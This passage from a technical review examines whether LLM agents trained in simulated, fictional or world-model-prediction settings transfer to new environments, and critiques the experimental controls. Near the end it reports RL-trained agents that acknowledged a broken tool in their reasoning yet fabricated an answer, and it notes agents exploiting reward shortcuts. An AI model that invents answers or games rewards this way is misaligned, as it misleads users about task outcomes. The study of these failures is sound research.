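The Tool Decathlon percentages match 35, 34 and 39 successes out of 108 tasks. The agent completed one fewer task after uncontrolled practice and four more after controlled practice, and both differences could easily be chance. The MCPMark result is stronger. Its category scores imply 29, 33 and 43 successes out of 127, though these counts don't quite match the published averages. On these counts, the agent completed 14 more tasks after controlled practice, a gain of about two standard errors.

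Zuo and colleagues call control "a prerequisite" for this kind of training to work. Uncontrolled practice added little here, but it is less clear which part of the control mattered. They attribute the failure to a lack of grounding, since a simulator without access to a database's contents has to make them up. But control may also have made the rewards more accurate, because the instructions defined success, and the practice harder, because tools sometimes failed. Giving the simulator the hidden details without asking for any obstacles would separate the effect of consistency from that of difficulty.

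The choice of simulator also matters. Zuo and colleagues generated 4,000 environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday digital work such as email, scheduling and file management. They trained the same 35B agent with two different simulators.

| Simulator used for training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
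| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The general-purpose simulator gave almost no benefit, while the specialised one raised the scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points. Qwen-AgentWorld's training data included no OpenClaw environments, so the simulator had to generalise to a new domain. The agent faced a smaller change, because it was both trained and tested on OpenClaw-style tasks. The two simulators may also differ in more than their specialised training, so a better control would be Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model that Zuo and colleagues turned into the simulator.

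Environments written as code avoid some of these problems. *EnvScaler* (2026) criticises simulator models for being inconsistent and keeping no lasting record of an environment's state. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) turned tools into programs that read and change a database, so a booking made at one step still exists at the next. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on filtered trajectories from such environments, and its score on the airline customer-service tasks of τ-bench rose from 25% to 42%. However, this training may be close to practice on the test itself, because the code their system generated for τ-bench's domains closely matched the benchmark's own.

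### PhantomEnvironments: a fictional world made by rules

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, September 2026) uses no language models in its environment. A program creates 1,000 fictional people, links them through family and friendship, and writes an article about each from a template. It also generates questions, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", and computes the answers from the relationships.

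The agent sees only the question. It has to look up Alice to find her parent, then the parent to find the friend, then the friend to find the sister. Each lookup is called a hop, and questions have up to seven hops. Kabra and colleagues left out questions beginning "how many" because an agent can too easily earn rewards on them without searching.

They trained four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on about 55,000 of these questions, using GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with articles from the 2018 Wikipedia. The search method and training budget were the same.

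The trained agents then took six tests. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue draw on the same 2018 Wikipedia as the real training questions. FRAMES uses articles from 2023 and requires up to 15 hops. The other two are versions of SynthWorlds, which uses data from January 2025. One version has real names, and the other replaces them with invented names but keeps the relationships.

According to *MemoReason* (2026), such matched pairs are useful because a gap in scores between real and fictional questions from different collections may reflect a difference in difficulty instead of memory.

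The table shows F1 scores for the two Qwen models from one of two training runs.

| Test | 3B, untrained | 3B, fictional training | 3B, real training | 7B, untrained | 7B, fictional training | 7B, real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
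| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training on fictional facts produced large gains on every test. Training on real facts produced larger gains where the test facts resembled the training facts, leading by up to 12 points on the three older tests. Training on fictional facts did better on FRAMES and on SynthWorlds with invented names.

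Kabra and colleagues conclude that fictional training transfers better once the test facts are newer than the training facts. The real-name version of SynthWorlds doesn't fit this neatly. It has the newest data, but real training is slightly ahead on it with both models, though within the margin of error. The conclusion also doesn't extend to the other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, for which fictional training narrowed the gap on the newer tests but didn't close it.

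The matched pair gives clearer evidence about memory. Before training, the 3B model scored 7.8 points higher with real names than with invented ones. The gap grew to 12.5 points after training on real data, but was only 1.1 points after training on fictional data. The agent trained on fictional data had apparently learned to rely on what it found. Familiarity with invented names may also have narrowed the gap, because that agent had practised only with them.

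That advantage does not apply to FRAMES, whose names and facts are real. But FRAMES questions, like the fictional ones, require long searches, whereas HotpotQA questions have two hops and Natural Questions usually needs a single lookup. The agent trained on fictional questions may have done better because it had practised longer searches. This is plausible because in *SearchGym*, raising the maximum from 6 to 12 hops in the fictional world substantially improved scores on hard live-web tests. Training on PhantomEnvironments questions limited to two hops would show how much of the lead on FRAMES remains.

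### A shortcut that needs no memory

Removing real facts does not guarantee that an agent learns to search well. Kabra and colleagues also trained agents on questions with extra conditions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading", and these agents transferred less well. A rare hobby or date of birth often let them find the right article by pasting the entire question into the search box, so they never learned to break questions down.

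The habit persisted on real questions. A MuSiQue question asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained with extra conditions searched for the whole question, then ran five nearly identical searches and gave the wrong song. The agent trained on plain chains first identified the performer as Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him and answered "Hey Jude".

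Both agents had learned the same commands and practised on the same fictional articles, so familiarity with the interface can't explain the difference in transfer. This makes the comparison a useful control for the other results. The result also resembles the page-extraction result from Qwen-AgentWorld. An agent learns whatever earns reward in the practice world, which may or may not be useful on the real web.

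### How far the agents moved

For the agent, PhantomEnvironments is only moderately distant from the real world, even though none of its facts are true. Kabra and colleagues used the same prompt and the same commands for searching and answering in training and testing, and the agent always received passages from an index of articles. The content and style of the articles changed, as did the range of questions. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as an executable set of rules. By that definition, replacing the facts creates new tasks but hardly a new environment.

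Moving to the live web is a bigger change because the results are noisier and real people wrote the pages. *LiteResearcher* (2026) tries to make this change smaller by building its virtual search world from real web pages, but this lets the agent use its memory again. Qwen-AgentWorld's agents transferred from fictional pages to the live web, but they searched and extracted pages in both settings.

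Part of the gains probably comes from practice with the search interface. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 16.8 to 55.8 on HotpotQA after training on fictional data, and its low starting score may mean that it had trouble using the search command at all. Training it only on one-hop fictional questions would teach the command without much practice in combining facts, and would show how much learning the command alone improves the score.

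The Qwen models learned more than how to issue the search command. They searched more when a question had more hops, and they did about as well in a new fictional world of the same size, where remembered names could not help. This is good evidence that they learned a search procedure that does not depend on particular facts, though it is still specific to search.

Transfer can fail even between search environments. The web-trained ASearcher agent scored 24.5% on the simpler questions in SearchGym's fictional world, while an agent of the same size trained in that world scored 71.6%. ASearcher's tendency to answer from snippets may explain much of this gap.

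None of these projects tested a search agent in an environment without a search engine. After training on real search questions, Xi and colleagues' 7B model improved in WebShop but got worse in ALFWorld. Testing the PhantomEnvironments agents in the same two environments would show whether practice on invented facts carries over any further.

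## Training the agent to predict what the environment will do

Agents that practised on invented facts learned a way of searching, which helps little without a search engine. Knowledge of how actions change an environment might transfer more widely. Some of this knowledge applies only to one environment, such as which appliance heats a potato in ALFWorld, but some holds almost anywhere. For example, a form returns an error if a required field is empty, and a command that has just failed will usually fail again. If this knowledge is the transferable part of experience, developers could teach it directly by training the agent to predict what each action will do. Every action produces an observation to compare with the prediction, so this training needs no reward for completing tasks.

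*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the idea some theoretical support by proving that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. However, the theorem does not show that learning such a model makes an agent competent, just as knowing how chess pieces move doesn't make someone a good player. The theorem also concerns only the environment in which the agent is already competent, so it does not establish that the agent's knowledge would help in other environments.

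### Learning from actions the expert did not take

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Kai Zhang and colleagues start with expert demonstrations and add the outcomes of other actions tried from the same states. In one ALFWorld example, the agent has to put two books in a bed. It is at a desk with three books on it, and the expert's next action is to take one. Examining the desk instead returns "Nothing happens", and checking the inventory shows that the agent is carrying nothing.

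In state prediction, which they call "implicit world modeling", the agent learns to write these outcomes itself. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ an action by the expert or an alternative, and $s'$ the observation that followed. The same model then learns to choose actions through ordinary SFT on the demonstrations. For ALFWorld, the researchers sampled eight alternatives at each of 21,031 expert steps. With the expert's own actions, this gave 189,279 outcomes to predict.

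Self-reflection uses the outcomes differently. The researchers show the model the expert's action, a few alternatives and what each led to, and ask it to explain why the expert's choice was best. The model then learns to produce the explanation $c$ and the expert's action $a^*$ from the state alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refl}} = -\sum_{(s,a^*,c)} \log p_\theta(c, a^* \mid s)$$

In the WebShop illustration, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt instead of a $30 red one. The explanation for this choice is that the red shirt exceeds the shopper's $20 budget. An agent that learns to check the budget before clicking can use that habit for other products.

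### What counts as out of domain

The researchers tested both methods on tasks they call out-of-domain. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, where it gives F1 scores.

| Test | Model | Untrained | SFT only | State prediction | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Llama 3B | 5.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | 4.7 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 8B | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
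| BFCLv3 | Llama 3B | 1.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen 7B | 7.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| BFCLv3 | Llama 8B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | Llama 3B | 24.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | Qwen 7B | 33.1 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA | Llama 8B | 37.0 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

Both methods beat SFT in every row, but each test uses a shifted version of the training environment rather than a new one. In ALFWorld, the agent does the same kinds of chores with the same commands in unfamiliar rooms. In SearchQA, it trains on one collection of questions and is tested on others. BFCLv3 tests the use of software tools over several turns, and its harder versions withhold a tool or a piece of information, or add a lot of irrelevant data. The results therefore do not show whether learning to predict outcomes in household tasks helps an agent with a different kind of task, such as shopping.

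The largest gain, from 63.3% to 78.1%, is probably not due to chance. The ALFWorld scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 128 tasks, and with that many tasks, the standard error of this 14.8-point gain is 5.6 points. The smaller models' gains of 3.1 and 6.2 points amount to four and eight tasks and could easily be noise.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with the 7B model and found almost no benefit from state prediction. Averaged over three runs in the unfamiliar rooms, SFT scored 77.6%, state prediction 78.1% and self-reflection 82.3%. State prediction's lead over SFT shrank from 6.2 points to 0.5, mainly because SFT did much better than in the original experiment. Self-reflection kept most of its lead. The replication did not include the 8B model.

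Extra training might also explain part of the original gains. Kai Zhang and colleagues state that every method used the same number of training steps, but their ALFWorld figures are inconsistent with this. With the published batch size of 16, two passes through the demonstrations take about 2,600 steps, while one pass through all the outcomes takes about 11,800. Unless they used only some of the outcomes or a larger batch, the state-prediction agents trained for much longer.

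In a control for self-reflection, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or outcomes. Training on these explanations lowered the 8B model's score on ordinary WebShop tasks from 47.3% to 25.0%, while self-reflection raised it to 58.2%. Extra reasoning text therefore can't explain the benefit of self-reflection. State prediction had no such control, and the published results do not include the agents' prediction accuracy. State prediction worked better with more alternatives per step, as expected if the agent learned from the outcomes, but more alternatives also meant more training data.

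### From single predictions to long tasks

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks. Besides using a model to simulate environments for an agent, they trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to make predictions itself. In each training example, the model read the history of an attempt and the latest action, then predicted the next observation in a single turn, without calling tools. A language model scored the predictions, programs checked some of them, and RL reinforced the better ones. They then tested the model, without further training, on seven tests that require long sequences of actions.

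| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 33.3 | 39.6 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 | 3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 | 5.2 |
| WideSearch (web research, item F1) | 33.4 | 46.2 | 12.8 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 | 11.3 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 | 9.7 |
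| BFCL v4 (function calling) | 62.3 | 71.3 | 9.0 |

According to Zuo and colleagues, the prediction training did not include the domains covered by the last three tests. However, BFCL v4 resembles some of the training data, which included calls to software tools and about 20,000 search trajectories. The model's largest gain on BFCL v4 was in web search, where its score rose from 67.5 to 83.0. Web search accounted for about a third of the overall gain, based on the weights that reproduce the published averages. The other two tests use OpenClaw-style tasks and are better evidence of transfer.

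It is harder to tell what transferred. Zuo and colleagues don't report a control trained with the same amount of RL on unrelated reasoning, such as mathematics. That control matters because they started from an internal checkpoint that had gone through only pre-training and general SFT. On both OpenClaw-style tests, the ordinary Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores within two points of the checkpoint after prediction training. The ordinary model's scores probably come from general RL, and if so, RL on many kinds of problems might produce the same gains.

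Another experiment by Zuo and colleagues also suggests that the model learned something other than how environments work. They trained the same checkpoint to predict only the output of a command-line terminal. Its score for predicting terminal output rose from 32.8 to 47.0, but its score for predicting search results rose almost as much, from 20.2 to 32.0. They attribute the gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions, but knowing how a shell handles errors hardly helps to predict what a search engine returns for a film title. The gains appeared within ten training steps, and such a fast improvement could also come from learning what kind of answer scores well.

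### Predictions in the agent's reasoning

Zuo and colleagues propose that the trained agent simulates an action in its reasoning before taking it. To test this, they looked for turns in Terminal-Bench 2.0 where the agent's written reasoning made an explicit prediction, and compared each prediction with the terminal's actual output. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after.

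In the main example, the agent has to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejects the list's address as unknown. The original model predicts that the server will choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, and keeps changing the routing settings until time runs out. The trained model predicts that the server checks the recipient first, so it adds the list to the table of known addresses and passes the test.

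The rise in accuracy shows only that better prediction and the gains occurred together, although Zuo and colleagues call it "direct evidence" that one caused the other. Greater knowledge of mail servers will improve both a model's predictions of their behaviour and its choice of settings, even if the model never uses the predictions to make the choice. The two models also made their predictions in different situations, and the next output may be easier to predict once an agent has fixed the main problem. Zuo and colleagues do not report whether attempts with more accurate predictions succeeded more often. They also measured accuracy only in the terminal, the largest domain in the training data, so the analysis does not explain the gains on OpenClaw tasks.

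A direct test would be to replace a correct prediction in the model's reasoning with a wrong one, let the model continue, and see whether its next action gets worse.

Zuo and colleagues cite *ECHO* (2026) as independent support. *ECHO* adds to ordinary RL by also training the agent to predict terminal output. This improves on RL alone and roughly doubles the single-attempt success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The comparison with RL alone is a stronger control than Zuo and colleagues have, but it still doesn't show whether the predictions have to be right for the training to help.

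### Training on wrong outcomes and coin flips

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined the method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*. The agent reasons about an action, predicts the next observation and earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real one. In the original experiments, this raised the ALFWorld success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. When ordinary RL followed, the agent reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for RL alone. By contrast, SFT on the same true outcomes, which teaches the agent to reproduce them word for word, cut success from 13.0% to 2.8%.

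Che and colleagues trained the same model with true outcomes, with outcomes taken from other steps, and with rewards decided by a coin flip. In other versions, they randomly shuffled the rewards among eight predictions for the same step, so a good prediction could get the reward for a bad one. All the agents then did ALFWorld chores, with or without a list of valid actions. The table gives percentages.

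| Training reward | Correct predictions | Success with list | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, with list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 |
| True outcomes | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 |
| Wrong outcomes | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 |
| True outcomes, swapped rewards | 52.0 | 28.4 | 71.5 | 6.2 |
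| Wrong outcomes, swapped rewards | 49.6 | 31.7 | 75.5 | 11.2 |

With the list, training on wrong outcomes produced 89% of the gain in single-attempt success that training on true outcomes did, and training on the coin flip produced 73%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on learning what actions do. Without the list, the agent trained on true outcomes predicted outcomes far better than the one trained on wrong outcomes but completed fewer tasks.

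All three rewards that carried no information about which prediction was better, including the coin flip and the swapped rewards, led to success rates between 28% and 32% with the list. This makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation for the coin-flip result. Random rewards also helped a little in VisualWebArena, where a 7B model that reads screenshots solved 80 of 201 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, up from 70.

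The agents seem to have improved mainly by making fewer basic errors. With the list, the untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps, compared with 14 to 20% after training with true outcomes, wrong outcomes or coin flips. The untrained model also spent a quarter of its steps in repetitive loops, which all three kinds of training almost eliminated. In one example, the agent trained on wrong outcomes has to heat an apple. It wrongly predicts that the microwave won't work because the apple isn't inside, considers the stove, then uses the microwave anyway and completes the task.

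When the agent had a list, it still mattered somewhat whether the outcomes were correct. Single-attempt success was 6 to 9 points higher with true outcomes than with the uninformative rewards. It was also 3 to 6 points higher with wrong outcomes than with those rewards, perhaps because the wrong outcomes were real ALFWorld observations and taught the agent what the game's replies usually look like.

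The audit doesn't refute the results in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. A 7B model that can rarely issue a valid command can improve a lot with almost any training, whereas Zuo and colleagues' model already solved 64% of SWE-Bench Verified. Che and colleagues also tested each agent in the environment it had trained on. They cite contrary evidence from a study of Rubik's cubes, in which models that represented the state of the cube more accurately gained more from later RL.

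It may also be better to train agents to predict only the changes that matter for their next decision. For an agent looking for a book, whether a drawer opens matters more than exactly which pens are inside. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), this approach worked better than predicting the whole observation in two environments and at two model sizes.

One could test whether knowledge of consequences transfers by training two more agents, one on Zuo and colleagues' task but with observations from the wrong steps, and one with the same amount of RL on mathematics, then comparing both with the original agent on OpenClaw tasks. If the original agent, which was trained on true observations, scored clearly higher, correct predictions would have contributed to the transfer. If all three scored about the same, the 11-point gain on Claw-Eval would be an effect of RL in general.

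## Tests that separate a learned abstraction from a memorised pattern

In Che and colleagues' experiment, an agent rewarded by coin flips more than doubled its success rate in ALFWorld. A higher score is therefore weak evidence about what an agent has learned, and at least three things could explain the transfer results. The agent may have memorised a pattern linking particular words in the prompt to particular commands. It may have learned an abstraction, such as checking that a command has worked before moving on, that still applies when names and places change. Chen and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write of "domain-agnostic" behaviour. Or the untrained model may already have had the ability, and training only made the model use it more often.

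### One chore, changed four ways

Suppose an ALFWorld task is to put a hot potato on the countertop. The agent finds the potato in the fridge and issues `take potato 1 from fridge 1`. It then walks to the microwave, issues `heat potato 1 with microwave 1` and puts the potato on the countertop. The first two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens if someone changes one feature of this task.

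| Change | In the potato task | After memorising a pattern | After learning an abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed actions | The prompt replaces `heat ... with` with `warm ... using` and explains it | The agent keeps issuing `heat`, even after error messages | It issues `warm potato 1 using microwave 1` |
| Reformatted observations | The fridge's contents appear as `fridge1: potato1, egg2`, not as a sentence | It overlooks the potato | It takes the potato |
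| Changed rule | The prompt states that the microwave is broken and that the stove heats food | It goes to the microwave | It goes to the stove |
| New goal, same surface | The kitchen is identical, but the potato must be cold | It heats the potato | It cools the potato in the fridge |

Reuse of an existing ability leads to the same predictions as a new abstraction, since an untrained model can also read instructions. Telling these two apart requires a comparison with the untrained model. The same comparison corrects for changes that make a task harder for everyone. If $T$ and $B$ are the scores of the trained and untrained models in the original environment, and $T'$ and $B'$ are their scores after the change, the share of the training gain that survives is

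$$S = \frac{T' - B'}{T - B}$$

A share near 1 means that the gain does not depend on the changed feature, and a share near 0 means that the gain depends almost entirely on that feature. A negative share means that the trained model does worse than the untrained one after the change. The studies below do not report this share, but several publish the scores needed to calculate it.

### Renamed commands after supervised fine-tuning

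The broadest renaming test, in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, covers 16 environments. The researchers replaced action names first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols, and kept a full description of every action in the prompt. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after SFT on recorded trajectories.

| Model and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
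| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |
| Gemma3-12B, ALFWorld | 22.5 → 46.0 | 25.0 → 31.5 | 27.0 → 13.0 |

When the names changed, Qwen3-8B kept about 90% of its gain from training in WebShop and 33 to 45% in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The number of commands may explain why the same training method produced a robust skill in one environment and a brittle one in another. WebShop has only two commands, so each appears in many training examples, and the researchers suggest giving agents more practice with each tool.

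The failures in ALFWorld look like memorisation. After the researchers renamed `go to` as `navigate to`, a trained agent kept issuing `go to` despite repeated messages that the command was invalid. Untrained models almost never did this.

The researchers also ran a version in which both the old and new names worked, and counted how often the agent used each. They then took the geometric mean of $(n_{\text{old}}+1)/(n_{\text{new}}+1)$ over all tasks. An agent that uses `go to` nine times and `navigate to` once in a task gets a value of 5 for that task, while one with no preference gets 1. AgentLM-13B, an older Llama 2 model trained on demonstrations, had a mean of 15.5 in ALFWorld. Its mean in WebShop was 1.0, even though renaming cut its score there from 61.2 to below 5. An agent that uses neither name also gets 1, so a low value does not prove that the agent is indifferent to names.

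Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found a similar collapse in the smaller AgentLM-7B. Its WebShop score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when `search` and `click` became `find` and `press`. But the same agent scored 75.7 when software replaced both names with neutral identifiers and translated its commands back, so it could shop under unfamiliar names. The software also rewrites the names in earlier turns, and this consistent history may have helped the agent more than the neutral names did.

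Even tiny changes in wording can greatly lower an agent's success rate. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) reworded ALFWorld's commands in four ways and adjusted the game to match. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Original | `heat ... using` for `heat ... with` | `move to` for `go to` | `from ... take` for `take ... from` | `potato1` for `potato 1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
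| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| AgentGym | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

The AgentGym and Agent-FLAN models had been trained on ALFWorld demonstrations. Changing "with" to "using" in the commands for heating, cooling and cleaning reduced Agent-FLAN's successes by two thirds, although only three of ALFWorld's six types of chore need those commands. The changes barely affected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they did not make the game much harder.

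Fu and colleagues conclude that such agents "simply memorize" which action follows which observation. Their own data suggest something less extreme. When they removed the ALFWorld demonstrations and retrained the two models, success fell to 5.9% for AgentGym and 1.5% for Agent-FLAN. The demonstrations had therefore added 56 and 66 points. If the retrained models would have scored equally low with the reworded commands, a little over half of each gain survived on average. (The paper counts this retraining as a fifth "perturbation", so its published averages mix changes of wording with changes of training data.)

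The third model, AgentRefine, learned from text worlds that GPT-4o invented, where the player makes mistakes and then corrects them. It never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no ALFWorld wording to memorise, which makes its steady scores weaker evidence of transfer than its 44.8% score on ALFWorld. The other two models scored far lower there when they also trained without ALFWorld.

A version trained without any corrections was as robust as a full version trained on the same amount of data, although Fu and colleagues attribute the robustness to learning from corrected mistakes. Over the original game and the four changes, the version without corrections averaged 48.8% and the full version averaged 48.5%. Halving the data cut the average to 31.0%. A large and varied set of invented worlds seems to have mattered more than the corrections.

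### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules instead of the names. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so a king, a six and two fours can be solved as $10 + 6 + 4 + 4$. In the test, a king counts as 13, so the same sum comes to 27 and the model has to find something like $(13 - 6) \times 4 - 4$. In the navigation task, the model learns to give compass directions such as "north", then has to use "left" and "right".

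They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows success rates for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, both under the new rules.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
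| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT made the model worse in every case, and RL made it better. The navigation results are striking, but RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points in the card game, where the model still failed about six times in seven.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that models generalise poorly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because the training prompt never changes. If "up" always means up during training, a model can score perfectly without using the instructions. To test this, they built a version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, in which the prompt asks for digits but the program accepts only the words used in training, so only an agent that ignores the prompt can succeed. The table gives success rates in per cent for their Qwen model.

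| Training on Sokoban | Usual commands | Digits | Random symbols | Fake version | Larger puzzle, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| SFT, fixed names, written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 3 | 28 |
| SFT, varied names | 91 | 89 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| SFT, varied names, written reasoning | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 55 | 0 | 10 |

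The 93% in the fake version is about as direct a sign of memorisation as a behavioural test can give. Varying the names during training removed the problem, so SFT need not lead to memorisation. RL did not fully prevent it, since success fell from 90% to 55% with random symbols. These scores are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests.

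Written reasoning gave partial protection even when names were fixed. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a policy trained in ALFWorld without written reasoning almost never succeeded in WebShop.

The last column shows the limits of renaming tests. The agent trained on varied names without reasoning coped well with new commands but solved only 9% of the larger puzzles. It had learned the reusable habit of looking up what a command means, but not a method of planning that works on bigger boards. Passing a renaming test therefore rules out the crudest kind of memorisation, but doesn't show how abstract the rest of the skill is.

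### Interface changes after reinforcement learning

Most policies in the transfer experiments were trained with RL, so renaming tests on RL-trained agents are the most relevant. Tajdini and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B to call software tools and tested it on 2,501 single requests. Training raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% with the original tool names and from 61.5% to 70.7% with neutral ones. The gain with neutral names was therefore about 96% as large as the gain with the original names.

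A harder test adds a second tool that does the same job more cheaply or quickly, and has the user ask for the better option. The familiar name now belongs to the wrong choice, and the trained model's accuracy falls to 29.3%. Tajdini and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having learned to follow names during training. But the untrained model falls to 24.2%, and both models keep about two fifths of their original accuracy, so the weakness existed before RL and RL hardly changed it. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 84.8% both before and after the change. It dropped to 60.2% only when the user didn't mention a preference.

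One remedy comes from robotics, where engineers vary a simulator's textures, friction and sensor noise so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range covered in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this idea to tools. Tajdini and colleagues go further and penalise the model for choosing differently when two interfaces offer equivalent tools. This raised AgentLM-7B's score with tools named `find` and `press` from 5.5 to 76.0. When they swapped the names, so that each suggested the other action, the agent scored zero with or without the penalty.

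In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL over a wider range of changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on address look-ups and simple calculations with invented tools. RL held up better than SFT when tool names became random strings, when the description of a familiar tool forbade its use, when a tool's multiplier changed from 0.5 to 0.1, and when the setting changed from addresses to medical registration.

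Both methods failed badly when the order of two tools was reversed, so that the agent needed the second tool's output before it could use the first. The instructions stated the new order, but both agents often followed the old one. The untrained model lost only 8.5 points from this change, while the SFT agent lost 28 to 40, depending on how long it had trained. At least for SFT, training had caused most of the problem, because the agent had learned a fixed sequence instead of learning that some steps depend on others.

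In some tests, a necessary tool broke and nothing could replace it, so the correct response was to say that the task was impossible. The untrained model did so in 12.2% of cases, and the SFT agent in less than 1%. The RL agent often acknowledged the failure in its reasoning and then made up an answer. Every training task had a solution, so the trained agents had learned to always give an answer. This habit would carry over to almost any environment and do harm in many of them.

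### How far training moves a model

Tests of behaviour do not show what has changed inside a model. To study this, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured how far training moved a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. One used RL, and the other two imitated a stronger model's solutions, one with and one without its long written reasoning.

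One test measures how far training moves a model's average hidden state. For each layer, it uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the hidden states vary most. It locates the average hidden state along these directions before and after training, averages these positions over the layers, and measures the distance between the two resulting points. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions, the untrained model's average score was 45.7.

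| | RL | SFT, with long reasoning | SFT, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on mathematics | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Shift on other reasoning tasks | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Shift on non-reasoning tasks | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |
| Score on non-reasoning tasks | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that RL transfers better because it preserves a model's internal structure. The non-reasoning rows are hard to reconcile with this explanation. RL and SFT with long reasoning moved the model almost equally far, but RL raised its score by 7.5 points and SFT lowered it by 24.6. The third version moved three times as far as the second but scored higher. The distance between two averages is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and measuring it along only two directions leaves out most of what the hidden states contain.

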